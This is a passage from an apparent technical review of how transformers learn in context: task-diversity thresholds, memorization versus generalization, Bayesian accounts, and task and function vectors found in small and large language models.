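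A smaller network with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training it four times as long did not change that. With fewer tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression early in training and later moved away. The step at which they began to move away grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, up to about 1,000 tasks. Above that number, this reversal did not occur during training, though it might have occurred with more training.

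The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ when the input dimension rose from 8 to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network could store more tasks.

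The transformer might also have memorized the training tasks only approximately. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training vector in the memorizing predictor's prior with a Gaussian centered on that vector, using the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor.

They call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the posterior predictive for the training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian inference, with a prior over all the tasks the training set could have contained. The result therefore counts against the claim that a transformer's prior is its training distribution, but not against the broader claim that its predictions follow Bayes' rule.

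The location of the threshold depends partly on how it is defined. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified model, where the training loss always falls but the test loss rises with few tasks and falls with many. It puts the boundary roughly where the test loss is six times the training loss, rather than where the test loss switches from rising to falling. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) separates two thresholds, one due to the speed of learning and the other probably due to limited capacity.

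### Labels from the weights or from the prompt

Classification makes it easier to tell whether an answer comes from the network's weights or from the prompt. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 classes of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labeled images followed by one to classify. Every class normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning. In "bursty" sequences, the class of the final image appeared three times in the prompt, so the network could copy the label from there instead.

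They tested in-context learning by assigning the labels 0 and 1 to new characters at random in each sequence, so the model could learn the labels only from the prompt. To test in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but included no other examples of the final image's class in the prompt.

In-context learning became stronger and in-weights learning weaker when sequences were more bursty, when the number of classes increased from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, and when the images within each class were more varied. In-context learning also improved when each class had several possible labels, with one chosen at random for each sequence. The log-loss argument predicts this last effect, because a stored label is no longer reliably correct. It predicts the others less directly, since both strategies can work in a bursty sequence with fixed labels, so how easily training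 can store each class must also matter.

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^a, with a near 1, so a few words are very common and many are rare. When Chan and colleagues gave the character classes this distribution with a = 1, one network could both recall the labels of common classes and learn the labels of new ones from the prompt. With evenly distributed classes, it could only learn from the prompt. Recurrent networks with similar numbers of parameters did not learn in context on the same data, which fits the LSTM's near-total failure at associative recall.

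Both strategies are forms of retrieval in this task, but only looking up labels in the prompt works for new characters.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps in nearly the same setting, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared and then gradually faded, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the change.

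This was surprising because the prompt always contained the right label. Singh and colleagues suggest that a network that stores the labels might eventually reach a lower loss than one that copies them from the prompt, because softmax attention never puts all its weight on the matching items. They did not test this explanation.

Adding classes slowed the decline of in-context learning, as did a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. Greater depth had no consistent effect. A moderate penalty on large weights prevented fading throughout the training runs, but left little or no in-weights learning. Raventós and colleagues likewise found that weight decay, which also penalizes large weights, favours the generalizing predictor.

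Singh and colleagues propose that the two strategies compete for space in the network's hidden states. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, but they were not consistently better at it when the training data allowed no other strategy, so width seems to help by reducing competition rather than by improving in-context learning itself. Weight decay also reduced the fading of in-context learning when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers, which would make sense if the labels are stored outside attention.

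Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, attribute the conflict to the transformer representing the context and the image it has to classify in the same space. Increasing the image encoder's output from 64 to 512 dimensions almost eliminated in-context learning, even though another layer reduced the output to 64 before it reached the transformer. The more detailed representation apparently made the image's label easier to store. They then built a network that encodes the context and the image separately and combines them with a dot product. It retained both in-context and in-weight learning in character classification and in an artificial arithmetic task, but the design so far handles only tasks whose answer is a single value.

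Chen and colleagues also found stronger in-context learning with 12 layers than with 4, but Singh and colleagues saw no clear trend with depth. Training time may explain the difference, since the checkpoints Chen and colleagues describe go up to 100,000 steps, too early to show the slow decline.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues combine the effects of task diversity and training time in one formula. They trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks in three settings:

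- In the urn setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball. The memorizing predictor averages over the training urns, while the generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each type, as in the coin example.
- The regression setting is the one described above, with less noise.
- In the classification setting, the items are noisy vectors with binary labels. The memorizing predictor compares the last item with every item stored from training and ignores the rest of the prompt. The generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the prompt and averages their labels, giving more weight to closer matches.

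In all three, the networks moved towards the generalizing predictor as the number of tasks rose. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they approached it early in training and later moved towards the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's forecast as a mixture of the two:

forecast = p × memorizing forecast + (1 − p) × generalizing forecast

They then treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. The log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor, log [p ÷ (1 − p)], are

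η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

Here N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. The exponent 1 − α reflects that neural networks learn more slowly than an ideal learner, which would gain evidence in proportion to N. The second term is a prior that favours simple predictors. K is the compressed size, in bits, of a predictor's program and data. It is larger for the memorizing predictor when there are many tasks, because its data include a table of them all. The three free parameters are α, β and γ.

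Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps, η is −10 and the memorizing predictor has almost no weight. After 40,000 steps, the two predictors have equal weight. After 90,000, η is +10 and the memorizing predictor has nearly all the weight. If more tasks raised the complexity term to 30 and halved ΔL to 0.05, the predictors would not have equal weight until 360,000 steps, nine times as many as before.

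In general, the memorizing predictor takes over when η passes zero, which happens at

N* = [complexity term ÷ (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted from their fitted model that N* would grow superlinearly with the number of tasks, though the form of the equation alone does not guarantee this. If ΔL stayed constant and the complexity term grew as the number of tasks to the power β, growth would be superlinear only if β exceeded 1 − α. But ΔL shrinks as the two predictors become more alike, which delays the takeover further, and if ΔL reached zero, the network would never switch.

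They tested the prediction in the urn setting with up to 512 tasks and 10 million training steps. The time did grow superlinearly, though the last two switches came later than the formula predicted.

### Explanation or redescription

The formula closely matches the networks' behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two across 72 combinations of setting, network and prompt length, each with 11 training runs. They fitted the formula's parameters on 80% of the conditions and kept the rest for testing. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' regression forecasts. Its average rank correlation with their forecasts in the urn setting was 0.97, and its agreement with them in classification was 0.92.

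A more flexible description could fit a separate mixing weight to every condition, but this would need over 900 parameters in many of these cases. Using three instead is a real gain, and removing any of them made the fit worse. Predicting how switching times grow also goes beyond summarising the data.

The formula still looks partly like a redescription of the results. The held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mostly tested interpolation. The fit also covered only sequences from the training tasks and left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor described the networks well. Wurgaft and colleagues refitted α, β and γ for each combination. They interpret the fall in β for wider networks as a weaker preference for simplicity, but the theory did not predict how fast β would fall.

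The measure of complexity is also a weak point, because the compressed size of a predictor's code may not match how hard the predictor is for a transformer to learn. In three classification cases, the formula underestimated memorization, and Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. Some networks also stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula implies a complete switch. Gradually lowering the learning rate reduced this problem in some runs, but the effect was sensitive to small changes in training.

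Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only move towards ridge. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge and the memorizing predictor, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. A falling distance to ridge therefore does not rule out later memorization. These runs don't settle whether the same happens in the networks of Raventós and colleagues, whose thresholds were in the thousands or tens of thousands of tasks.

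Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, call the Wurgaft framework "phenomenological", since it assumes both a scaling law and a preference for simplicity. They derive the amount of data needed in the urn setting, which they describe as a set of D topics, each with its own probabilities for K tokens. An ideal learner that has to estimate the topics from N documents of T tokens has an average excess loss, compared with the memorizing predictor, of about

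D(K − 1) ÷ (2NT)

The numerator is the number of free parameters in the topics. With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and documents of 128 tokens, the excess is 0.048 nats per token after 1,280 documents and a tenth of that after 12,800. The generalizing predictor needs only a simple map from token counts to probabilities, which has K² parameters regardless of D. Here that is 1,024 parameters, compared with 15,872 for the topics, so a network can learn to generalize first and memorize later.

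Transformers matched both predictions, which had no fitted parameters. Their loss on unseen topics first fell and later rose as the amount of training data grew. This agreement is stronger support for an explanation based on the data, because no parameter could be adjusted to make a wrong prediction fit. But the derivation assumes an ideal statistical learner without showing why gradient descent should behave like one, and it covers only the simplest of the three settings.

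The two theories make similar predictions despite their different assumptions. Memorization should prevail once the excess loss falls below ΔL, which happens at roughly N = D(K − 1) ÷ (2TΔL). This threshold is proportional to the number of topics if ΔL is constant, and grows faster than linearly if ΔL shrinks as topics are added. The result is similar to that of Wurgaft and colleagues but doesn't require compressed program sizes or a fitted β.

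### Delayed generalisation in modular arithmetic

Networks can also change in the opposite direction, from memorizing to generalising. In "grokking", a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only after much more training. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, studied this with tasks of the form

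z = ax + by (mod p)

where the network sees examples of x, y and z but never the task's coefficients a and b. For instance, if a = 3, b = 6 and p = 7, the inputs 1 and 2 give 15, which leaves a remainder of 1. When p is prime, two suitable demonstrations determine both coefficients.

A six-layer transformer was trained on 32 to 512 tasks, with up to 32 demonstrations. With 256 or more training tasks, it could solve new tasks on inputs it had seen in training. Solving new tasks on new inputs required the highest numbers of training tasks and also depended on the share of possible inputs used in training.

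Qchohi and Rossi also estimated how uncertain the trained network's weights were. They sampled several plausible sets of weights and computed

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the forecasts

The uncertainty is 1 bit if one sampled network is certain the answer is 3 and another is certain it is 5, but zero if both give 3 and 5 equal probability, because they agree. It dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, where the network began to solve new tasks. During training, the uncertainty peaked before accuracy reached its threshold, so it could signal generalisation without labelled test data.

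The posterior in this calculation is over the network's weights, not over the latent task in the prompt. The drop shows that the predictions from plausible sets of weights came to agree, but not that they matched the posterior predictive for the demonstrations.

To explain the delay, Qchohi and Rossi analysed ordinary Bayesian linear regression with d inputs and n training points. If λ = d/n and the prior is weak, the delay between the uncertainty peaks on training data and new data is proportional to

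log [1 ÷ (1 − √λ)] ÷ (1 − √λ)²

for a fixed n and noise level. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.81 makes it about 83 times as long, because some directions in the data become very slow to learn. The model reproduces the delay but has no prompt and no tasks to infer, so it can't explain how a transformer learns to find a and b from demonstrations.

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does not produce grokking either. The memorizing predictor never has a higher average loss on the training tasks than the generalizing one, so in the formula more training can only increase the memorizing predictor's weight. The formula may differ from networks that grok partly because its memorizing predictor stores tasks and can apply each one to new inputs, while a network that has not yet grokked may have stored only the answers to particular inputs.

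## How small transformers represent tasks internally

A network that behaves like the memorizing predictor may represent a posterior over stored tasks, or it may reach the same predictions another way. Researchers can investigate which it does in small transformers by reading and altering the hidden states.

### Reading, removing and replacing

The simplest method is a linear fit. The researcher collects hidden states from many sequences and finds the weighted sums of their entries that best predict some quantity, such as the posterior probability of a task. R² is the share of the variation in that quantity that the fit explains. As with the probes of Akyürek and colleagues, a high R² does not prove that the network uses the information. A low R² can also be misleading. In 128 dimensions, a random vector has on average only 2/128 (1.6%) of its squared length in any given plane, so chance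 alone would produce a small overlap between a hidden state and a plane.

Interventions show what the network uses. If P projects a hidden state h onto a chosen set of directions, the altered state is

h′ = h − γPh

With γ = 1, this removes the component in those directions. If the forecasts get worse, the network was relying on it. A larger γ reverses the component's direction. Patching instead replaces a component with one from another sequence. This is a more specific test, because the forecasts should change to suit the other sequence.

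Circuit tracing applies the same idea to the connections between a network's parts. The researcher replaces the vector passed from one part to another with its average over many sequences, removing the information specific to the current sequence, and then uses KL divergence to measure how much the network's prediction changes. The circuit consists of the connections where this replacement changes the prediction most.

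### Two circuits for Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced the circuits of two-layer transformers trained on K Markov chains. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, which stayed fixed throughout training. They compared the networks' forecasts with four predictors:

| | Evidence from single states | Evidence from neighbouring pairs |
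|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Infers the stored chain from how often each state occurs, then applies its table | Infers the stored chain from the transitions, then applies its table |
| Generalizing | Forecasts each state by how often it has occurred | Forecasts each state by how often it has followed the current one |

In a Markov chain the next state depends only on the current one, so the best memorizing predictor and the best generalizing predictor both use pairs of states. All the networks began close to the generalizing predictor for single states. Networks trained on few chains then memorized them, at first using single states and gradually using pairs. Networks trained on many chains switched abruptly to the generalizing predictor for pairs. Networks trained on an intermediate number made the same switch but afterward memorized their chains.

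The circuit behind the abrupt switch was a statistical induction head, which averages over everything that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorizing circuit was quite different. Its second attention layer did no matching and spread its attention over the whole sequence. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last feed-forward layer decodes the average together with the current state:

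φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

forecast = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The encoding has to be nonlinear. If λ were the sum of one vector for the first state and another for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB would have almost the same average, although the first switches at every step and the second only about half the time.

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector. When they took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and patched it into a sequence from another, the network's predictions followed the first chain's transition table. During training, the information in φ about the chain's identity grew towards its maximum of log₂ K bits, which is 6 bits for K = 64 chains. Linear fits suggested that φ encodes the posterior over the stored chains rather than the transition frequencies.

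However, a task vector does not always indicate retrieval. Gibson and colleagues also trained a simplified version of the memorizing circuit that could not form an induction head. With very many chains and a φ of at least about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in a transition table, the circuit predicted new chains almost optimally. Here φ carried statistics from the prompt, and the decoder had no stored chain to look up.

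### Two limits on memorization

The lower of the two task-diversity thresholds, at about 94 chains, arises because the circuits compete during training. An induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, whereas memorizing takes longer with more chains. The circuit that first predicts better gains influence over the output and then receives more of the gradient, which slows the other circuit's learning. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains with different starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

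They tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit developed. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence made memorizing easier and raised the threshold about tenfold.

The two halves of the induction head are of little use without each other, so the loss is nearly flat at first and the head then forms abruptly. Gibson and colleagues studied a model with only eight parameters besides its position weights and found two weak regularities that push both halves in the right direction. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. As their theory predicted, when they removed this regularity from the data, the first half grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

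The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, probably reflects limited capacity. Below it, a network with an induction head eventually memorizes the chains, but the time this takes grows as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a second extrapolation, from the share of chains that the networks memorized, gives about 5,000. In the simplified circuit, capacity grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of φ, up to about 100. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut capacity by a factor of ten, while changing the encoder made little difference. This suggests that producing the right probabilities for a chain is harder than recognizing it.

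Yan and colleagues separated the amount of data from capacity in another way, by training networks on three common chains and a varying number of rare ones. The network stopped memorizing at about 32 rare chains when its hidden states had 32 dimensions, and at about 390 when they had 512. When they instead held the amount of data per rare chain constant, the network kept memorizing in every test, up to 256 chains. This fits the idea of a race, since a chain that appears less often takes longer to memorize.

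### Hidden states that carry a posterior

Shai and colleagues had earlier studied transformers trained on a single hidden Markov model. They looked for the belief state, which is the set of probabilities that exact filtering gives to the possible current states. With three states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and they found that a linear map from the network's activations recovers these points. Because the process never changed, these probabilities were about its current state, not about the task.

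Yan and colleagues looked for a posterior over tasks. They trained transformers on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains, at first with three tasks in each setting. For a given layer, they define the task vector of task k as

θₖ = mean hidden state for task k − mean hidden state over all tasks

in the limit of a long context. Subtracting the overall mean makes the task vectors add up to zero, so three of them form a triangle around the origin. Their proposal is that

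h ≈ μ + Σ βₖ θₖ + ν

where μ is the mean hidden state at that position and ν depends only on the current token. The weights βₖ are never negative and add up to 1. If the network is Bayesian, each βₖ should equal the posterior probability of task k.

With the two coins from the first section, the task vectors would be θ and −θ. Before any tosses, they have equal weights and cancel. After one head, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the weighted sum is 0.6θ. After 12 heads in 20 tosses, it is 0.99θ. The hidden state starts midway between the task vectors and moves towards one of them as evidence accumulates.

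The trained networks largely followed this formula in their middle layers. In the Markov network, the fitted weights explained 98% of the variation in the exact posterior on held-out data, and the task with the largest weight was always the most probable one. Random vectors of the same length explained only 16%. A clustering method that did not use the task labels found almost the same task vectors, so the labels did not create the pattern. The formula worked less well near the output, where the hidden state mostly reflected the forecast. In the Markov network's last layer, it explained only 52% of the variation.

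Part of the match with the posterior is unavoidable, because with three known dice an accurate forecast usually determines the posterior. Any network that predicts well must therefore carry that information in some form. The fits also show that the information is present several layers before the output, as a simple weighted sum.

Steering provides stronger evidence. Yan and colleagues replaced the weights in the hidden state with randomly chosen ones and compared the output with the forecast that those weights imply. Steering reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Swapping two of the task vectors raised the divergence for Markov chains to 0.14, and steering to the single most probable task instead of the mixture gave 0.09. The network can therefore combine stored tasks in graded proportions, as the posterior predictive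 requires, rather than only picking one.

### Separate directions for stored and new tasks

Weights on three stored dice cannot describe every new die, because the six face probabilities have five degrees of freedom and the triangle of task vectors has only two dimensions. To study how one network handles both stored and new tasks, Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training sequences from three common tasks and the rest from up to 1,024 rare tasks. With enough rare tasks, the networks also predicted well on tasks they had not seen in training.

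As the number of rare tasks grew, the hidden states for new tasks moved out of the plane of the common task vectors until they were nearly perpendicular to it. They had overlapped with that plane early in training, so the model learned the separation, which was not just an effect of having many dimensions.

Yan and colleagues then suppressed two sets of directions, one set at a time. The first was the plane of the common task vectors. For the second, they searched the directions perpendicular to that plane for those whose suppression most damaged predictions on rare tasks. The table gives the damage as a percentage of the in-context gain, which is how much the context normally reduces the loss. At 100%, the context no longer helps.

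| Setting | Task plane suppressed: common tasks | Task plane suppressed: new tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: common tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This is a double dissociation, in which each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other. It is good evidence that the network handles stored and new tasks differently, but the percentages exaggerate how much it depends on each set of directions. For dice, Yan and colleagues subtracted 1.5 times the component in the task plane and 2.5 times the perpendicular component. The first intervention reversed the task component and left it at half its original size, pointing towards the wrong tasks, which helps to explain how the loss could exceed 100%. Subtracting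 random perpendicular directions in the same way caused a loss of only 3%, so the size of the subtraction does not explain the selectivity.

The search ensured that the second set of directions was perpendicular to the task plane and important for rare tasks. More surprisingly, suppressing these directions hardly hurt performance on common tasks, though only in the middle layers. In the last layer of the dice network, suppressing them also removed about 80% of the gain on common tasks.

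Linear fits suggest that, for dice, these directions increasingly reflect how often each face has come up, with R² rising from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.88 in the last. In the last layer of the Markov network, they seem to reflect mainly how often each state has followed the current one. The generalizing predictor needs these counts. A single network can thus hold a posterior over stored tasks in some directions and the statistics for a much broader prior in others. Yan and colleagues leave open how the network turns those statistics into predictions for new tasks.

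### Where task vectors break down

Dice and Markov chains suit task vectors because, once the task is known, only the current token matters for predicting the next one. Yan and colleagues also tested sequences without this property. Each latent task was one of the 16,796 possible strings of 20 balanced brackets, which are longer versions of strings like (()()). The brackets appeared in order at random positions among meaningless background tokens.

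The network reached nearly the lowest possible loss, but its hidden states did not separate into a task component plus a token component. At positions that required matching distant brackets, the latent string and the last three brackets left almost all the variation in the hidden states unexplained. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% unexplained. The entire sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the hidden states apparently encoded the whole history.

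This counts against task vectors as a general description of hidden states but not against the Bayesian account. The brackets seen so far rule out every string that begins differently and leave the relative probabilities of the remaining strings unchanged. A network that stores this history therefore has all the information in the posterior, but a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors does not capture the form in which it is stored. Long memory alone does not explain the failure, because the task-vector description still worked for Markov chains that depend on up to ten previous tokens once Yan and colleagues took those tokens into account.

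### Gathering evidence in stages

The circuits of Gibson and colleagues summarise the context in one pass, but deeper networks can do so in stages. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy study when this helps by limiting the total number of values a transformer can pool from its context. A one-layer network has to select all of these values at once, while a deep network can select later ones based on earlier results. The intermediate task vector stores the results so far, and the feed-forward layers use it to determine what attention collects next.

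Whether this is useful depends on the prior. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, a measurement reduces uncertainty by the same amount whatever its result. The best later measurements can therefore be chosen in advance, and depth brings no advantage for the same total budget.

Raj and Reddy then construct a prior shaped like a binary tree, in which each task is a path from the root to a leaf. Each branching point has a coefficient that is zero unless the path passes through that point, and the coefficient's sign indicates which way the path turns. An adaptive network measures the coefficient at the root, follows the branch indicated by the sign, measures the next coefficient, and so on. A one-layer network has no information about which branching points the path will reach. It can measure a combination of all the coefficients at a given depth, but only one of them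 is nonzero, so the signal is weaker, by a factor of four when there are 16 branching points at that depth. In a worked example with a tree of depth 8, noise hides the path beyond a depth of about 2.8 with this method and 5.6 with the adaptive one.

Trained networks with linear attention behaved largely as predicted. Deep and shallow networks did equally well with the Gaussian prior. With the tree prior, the deep network outperformed the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could find but did worse than their adaptive procedure. When they replaced the network's attention keys with those it had computed for another task, the error was large if that task's path diverged near the root and the patch began in an early layer, and small if the paths diverged late. So what the network computes in early layers affects what it attends to later.

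The adaptive network still infers a latent task from evidence, but limits on communication between positions prevent it from using all the evidence in the context. This bottleneck may be why its predictions differ from the exact posterior predictive, even if it makes good use of the evidence it collects. Raj and Reddy designed their main architecture to make the stages visible, but depth also helped more conventional transformers, including ones with softmax attention.

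### Recalling facts from an unfamiliar prompt

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-layer transformer to study contextual recall, the ability to complete prompts like the one about Marie Curie. Each training document described one of 256 subjects. Each fact followed 80 filler tokens, whose pattern indicated which of eight types of fact came next. The test prompts listed facts of the same type about different subjects, without the filler.

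The network learned the facts but got almost none of the test prompts right. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it on prompts about half of the subjects. Afterwards it could recall facts about the other half in the new format, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught it a new way to retrieve facts it already stored. It also succeeded when the fine-tuning examples contained one to five filler tokens before each fact, so it did not need to train on the exact test format.

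After fine-tuning, the output of the second attention layer formed clusters by type of fact, and the clusters became more distinct with more demonstrations. Moving this output from the average for one type towards the average for another shifted the network's answers to the second type. This supports the view that the output acts as a task vector that selects which stored fact to retrieve.

Vasudeva and colleagues also worked out how a single attention layer could do this with two heads. One head raises the scores of all facts of the right type, and the other lowers the scores of facts about other subjects. The right fact is the only one that the first head raises and the second doesn't lower, much as in the context-gated retrieval of Choraria and colleagues. Fine-tuning mainly has to change the first head, which learns to recognise the type from the demonstrations instead of an explicit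 cue. In a simplified task with such a cue, trained heads took on these two roles during pretraining.

Each training document covered a single subject, so the test prompts never occurred in training and the training loss did not constrain the predictions for them. The initial failure is therefore not evidence against Bayesian inference. GPT-3 completed the Curie prompt without special fine-tuning, perhaps because ordinary text contains many lists and tables in which neighbouring entries share a type of fact. So the failure also does not imply that language models need such fine-tuning for contextual recall.

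### Similar patterns in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 familiar word tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating from English to French, and unnatural variants, such as giving a word's first letter. In each model, they chose the layer where the task vectors best fitted the familiar tasks, which was always around the middle of the network.

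They then tested whether the largest weight identified the right task out of five. After one demonstration, it did so 18% to 32% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. After four, it did so at least 97% of the time in every model. With 20 demonstrations, the hidden states for familiar tasks were close to the right task vector, while those for the unnatural variants stayed mostly outside the space that the task vectors span. The exception was Google's Gemma-3-4B, where the familiar and unnatural tasks overlapped.

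No exact posterior is available for these tasks, and Yan and colleagues did not intervene on the pretrained models. Weights that settle on the right task are consistent with Bayesian inference, but also with any other method that identifies the task.

Another experiment is evidence against a simple posterior. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, up to 128 statements by one of three personas and fitted the weights of the three persona vectors. For a psychopathic persona, the weight rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.40 after one, 0.60 after 16 and 0.95 after 128. After the first statement, the odds were therefore about 4 to 3 in favor of this persona over each of the others. If every statement independently provided that much evidence, 16 of them would give odds of about 100 to 1 and a weight of 0.98. The early values are rough because there were only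 three sequences per persona, but the rise looks much too slow for a simple posterior.

When the researchers mixed statements from two personas, each persona's weight rose almost linearly with its share of the statements (correlation 0.985). A posterior over single personas would move sharply towards the majority, just as 12 heads in 20 tosses gave odds of 256 to 1. The weights behaved more like a running average of the statements. They could still be Bayesian under a prior that allows mixed personas, but nobody has measured the model's prior.

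### Bayesian inference by lookup

The small networks suggest a way for retrieval to carry out Bayesian inference. The memorizing circuit could encode each pair of neighbouring states as a list of the pair's log transition probabilities, one for each stored chain. Summing these lists over a sequence would give the log likelihood of each chain, and a softmax would turn these into the posterior if the chains have equal priors. Attention averages the lists instead of summing them, so the decoder would also need the length of the sequence. Without it, one coin toss that lands heads would count as much as 20 tosses that all land heads.

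Yan and colleagues prove that a transformer can complete the calculation by lookup. In their construction, a feed-forward layer has one unit for each combination of a stored task i and a possible current token j. The unit computes

max(0, αᵢ + [1 if the current token is j, otherwise 0] − 1)

where αᵢ is the posterior probability of task i. The result is αᵢ if j is the current token and zero if it is not. Each unit's output weights store the forecast for its task and token, so the units' outputs add up to the posterior predictive. For three chains with six states, 18 units are enough.

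Experiments support much of this mechanism for a few stored tasks with simple structure. The hidden states track the exact posterior, and changing the weights changes the forecasts roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The proof shows only that such a lookup is possible, and neither group has shown that the later layers of a trained network use these units.

The construction also cannot fully explain how a network represents many tasks, because it needs at least as many dimensions as there are tasks and tokens combined. The hidden states of Gibson and colleagues' network had 64 dimensions, enough for 54 ten-state chains, but the share of chains it memorized began to fall only above about 256 chains. With that many chains, different weightings of the chains can produce the same hidden state, so the network must be using a more compressed code for the posterior, or an approximation to it.

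## Task vectors and attention heads in large language models

Researchers can check a small network's hidden states against an exact posterior, but they cannot do this with a large language model. They can, however, copy part of the large model's internal state from one prompt to another and test whether the model then performs the first prompt's task. Two groups did this in 2023, and their results remain the main support for the retrieval account in models trained on ordinary text.

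### One vector in place of the demonstrations

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use this example:

```
Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →
```

They asked whether the model's work on such a prompt splits into two steps. The first would compress the demonstrations into a vector θ without using the query ("Corn"). The second would apply θ to the query without going back to the demonstrations. Nothing in a transformer enforces this split, because the final arrow can attend to both the query and the demonstrations in every layer. Hendel and colleagues therefore imposed it:

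1. They ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and recorded the hidden state at the final arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
2. They ran the model again on "Corn →" alone.
3. At layer L of the second run, they replaced the arrow's hidden state with the recorded one and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps information about corn out of the vector, and the short second prompt prevents the later layers from attending to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues chose L by its accuracy on separate data, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model.

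Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as translating words, forming plurals and naming capitals. The task vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%. Vectors from different demonstrations of the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks. When the researchers converted the French-to-English vector into next-token scores, the top tokens included "English", a word that did not appear in the prompt.

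### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the outputs of individual attention heads, since only attention can bring information from the demonstrations to the final position. Their method has four steps:

1. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the final position over many prompts.
2. They shuffled the outputs among a prompt's demonstrations, so that the pairs no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
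3. They averaged this effect over all tasks and kept the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448 heads.
4. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the selected heads. The sum is the function vector.

They added this vector to the hidden state at the final position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation.

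| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Query alone, with function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| Shuffled demonstrations, with function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so these figures are shares of its usual few-shot performance. The vector worked better with shuffled demonstrations, presumably because they still show the format and the kind of answer. When the prompt contained only the query, selecting heads mattered a great deal, since adding the average of the whole hidden state instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%.

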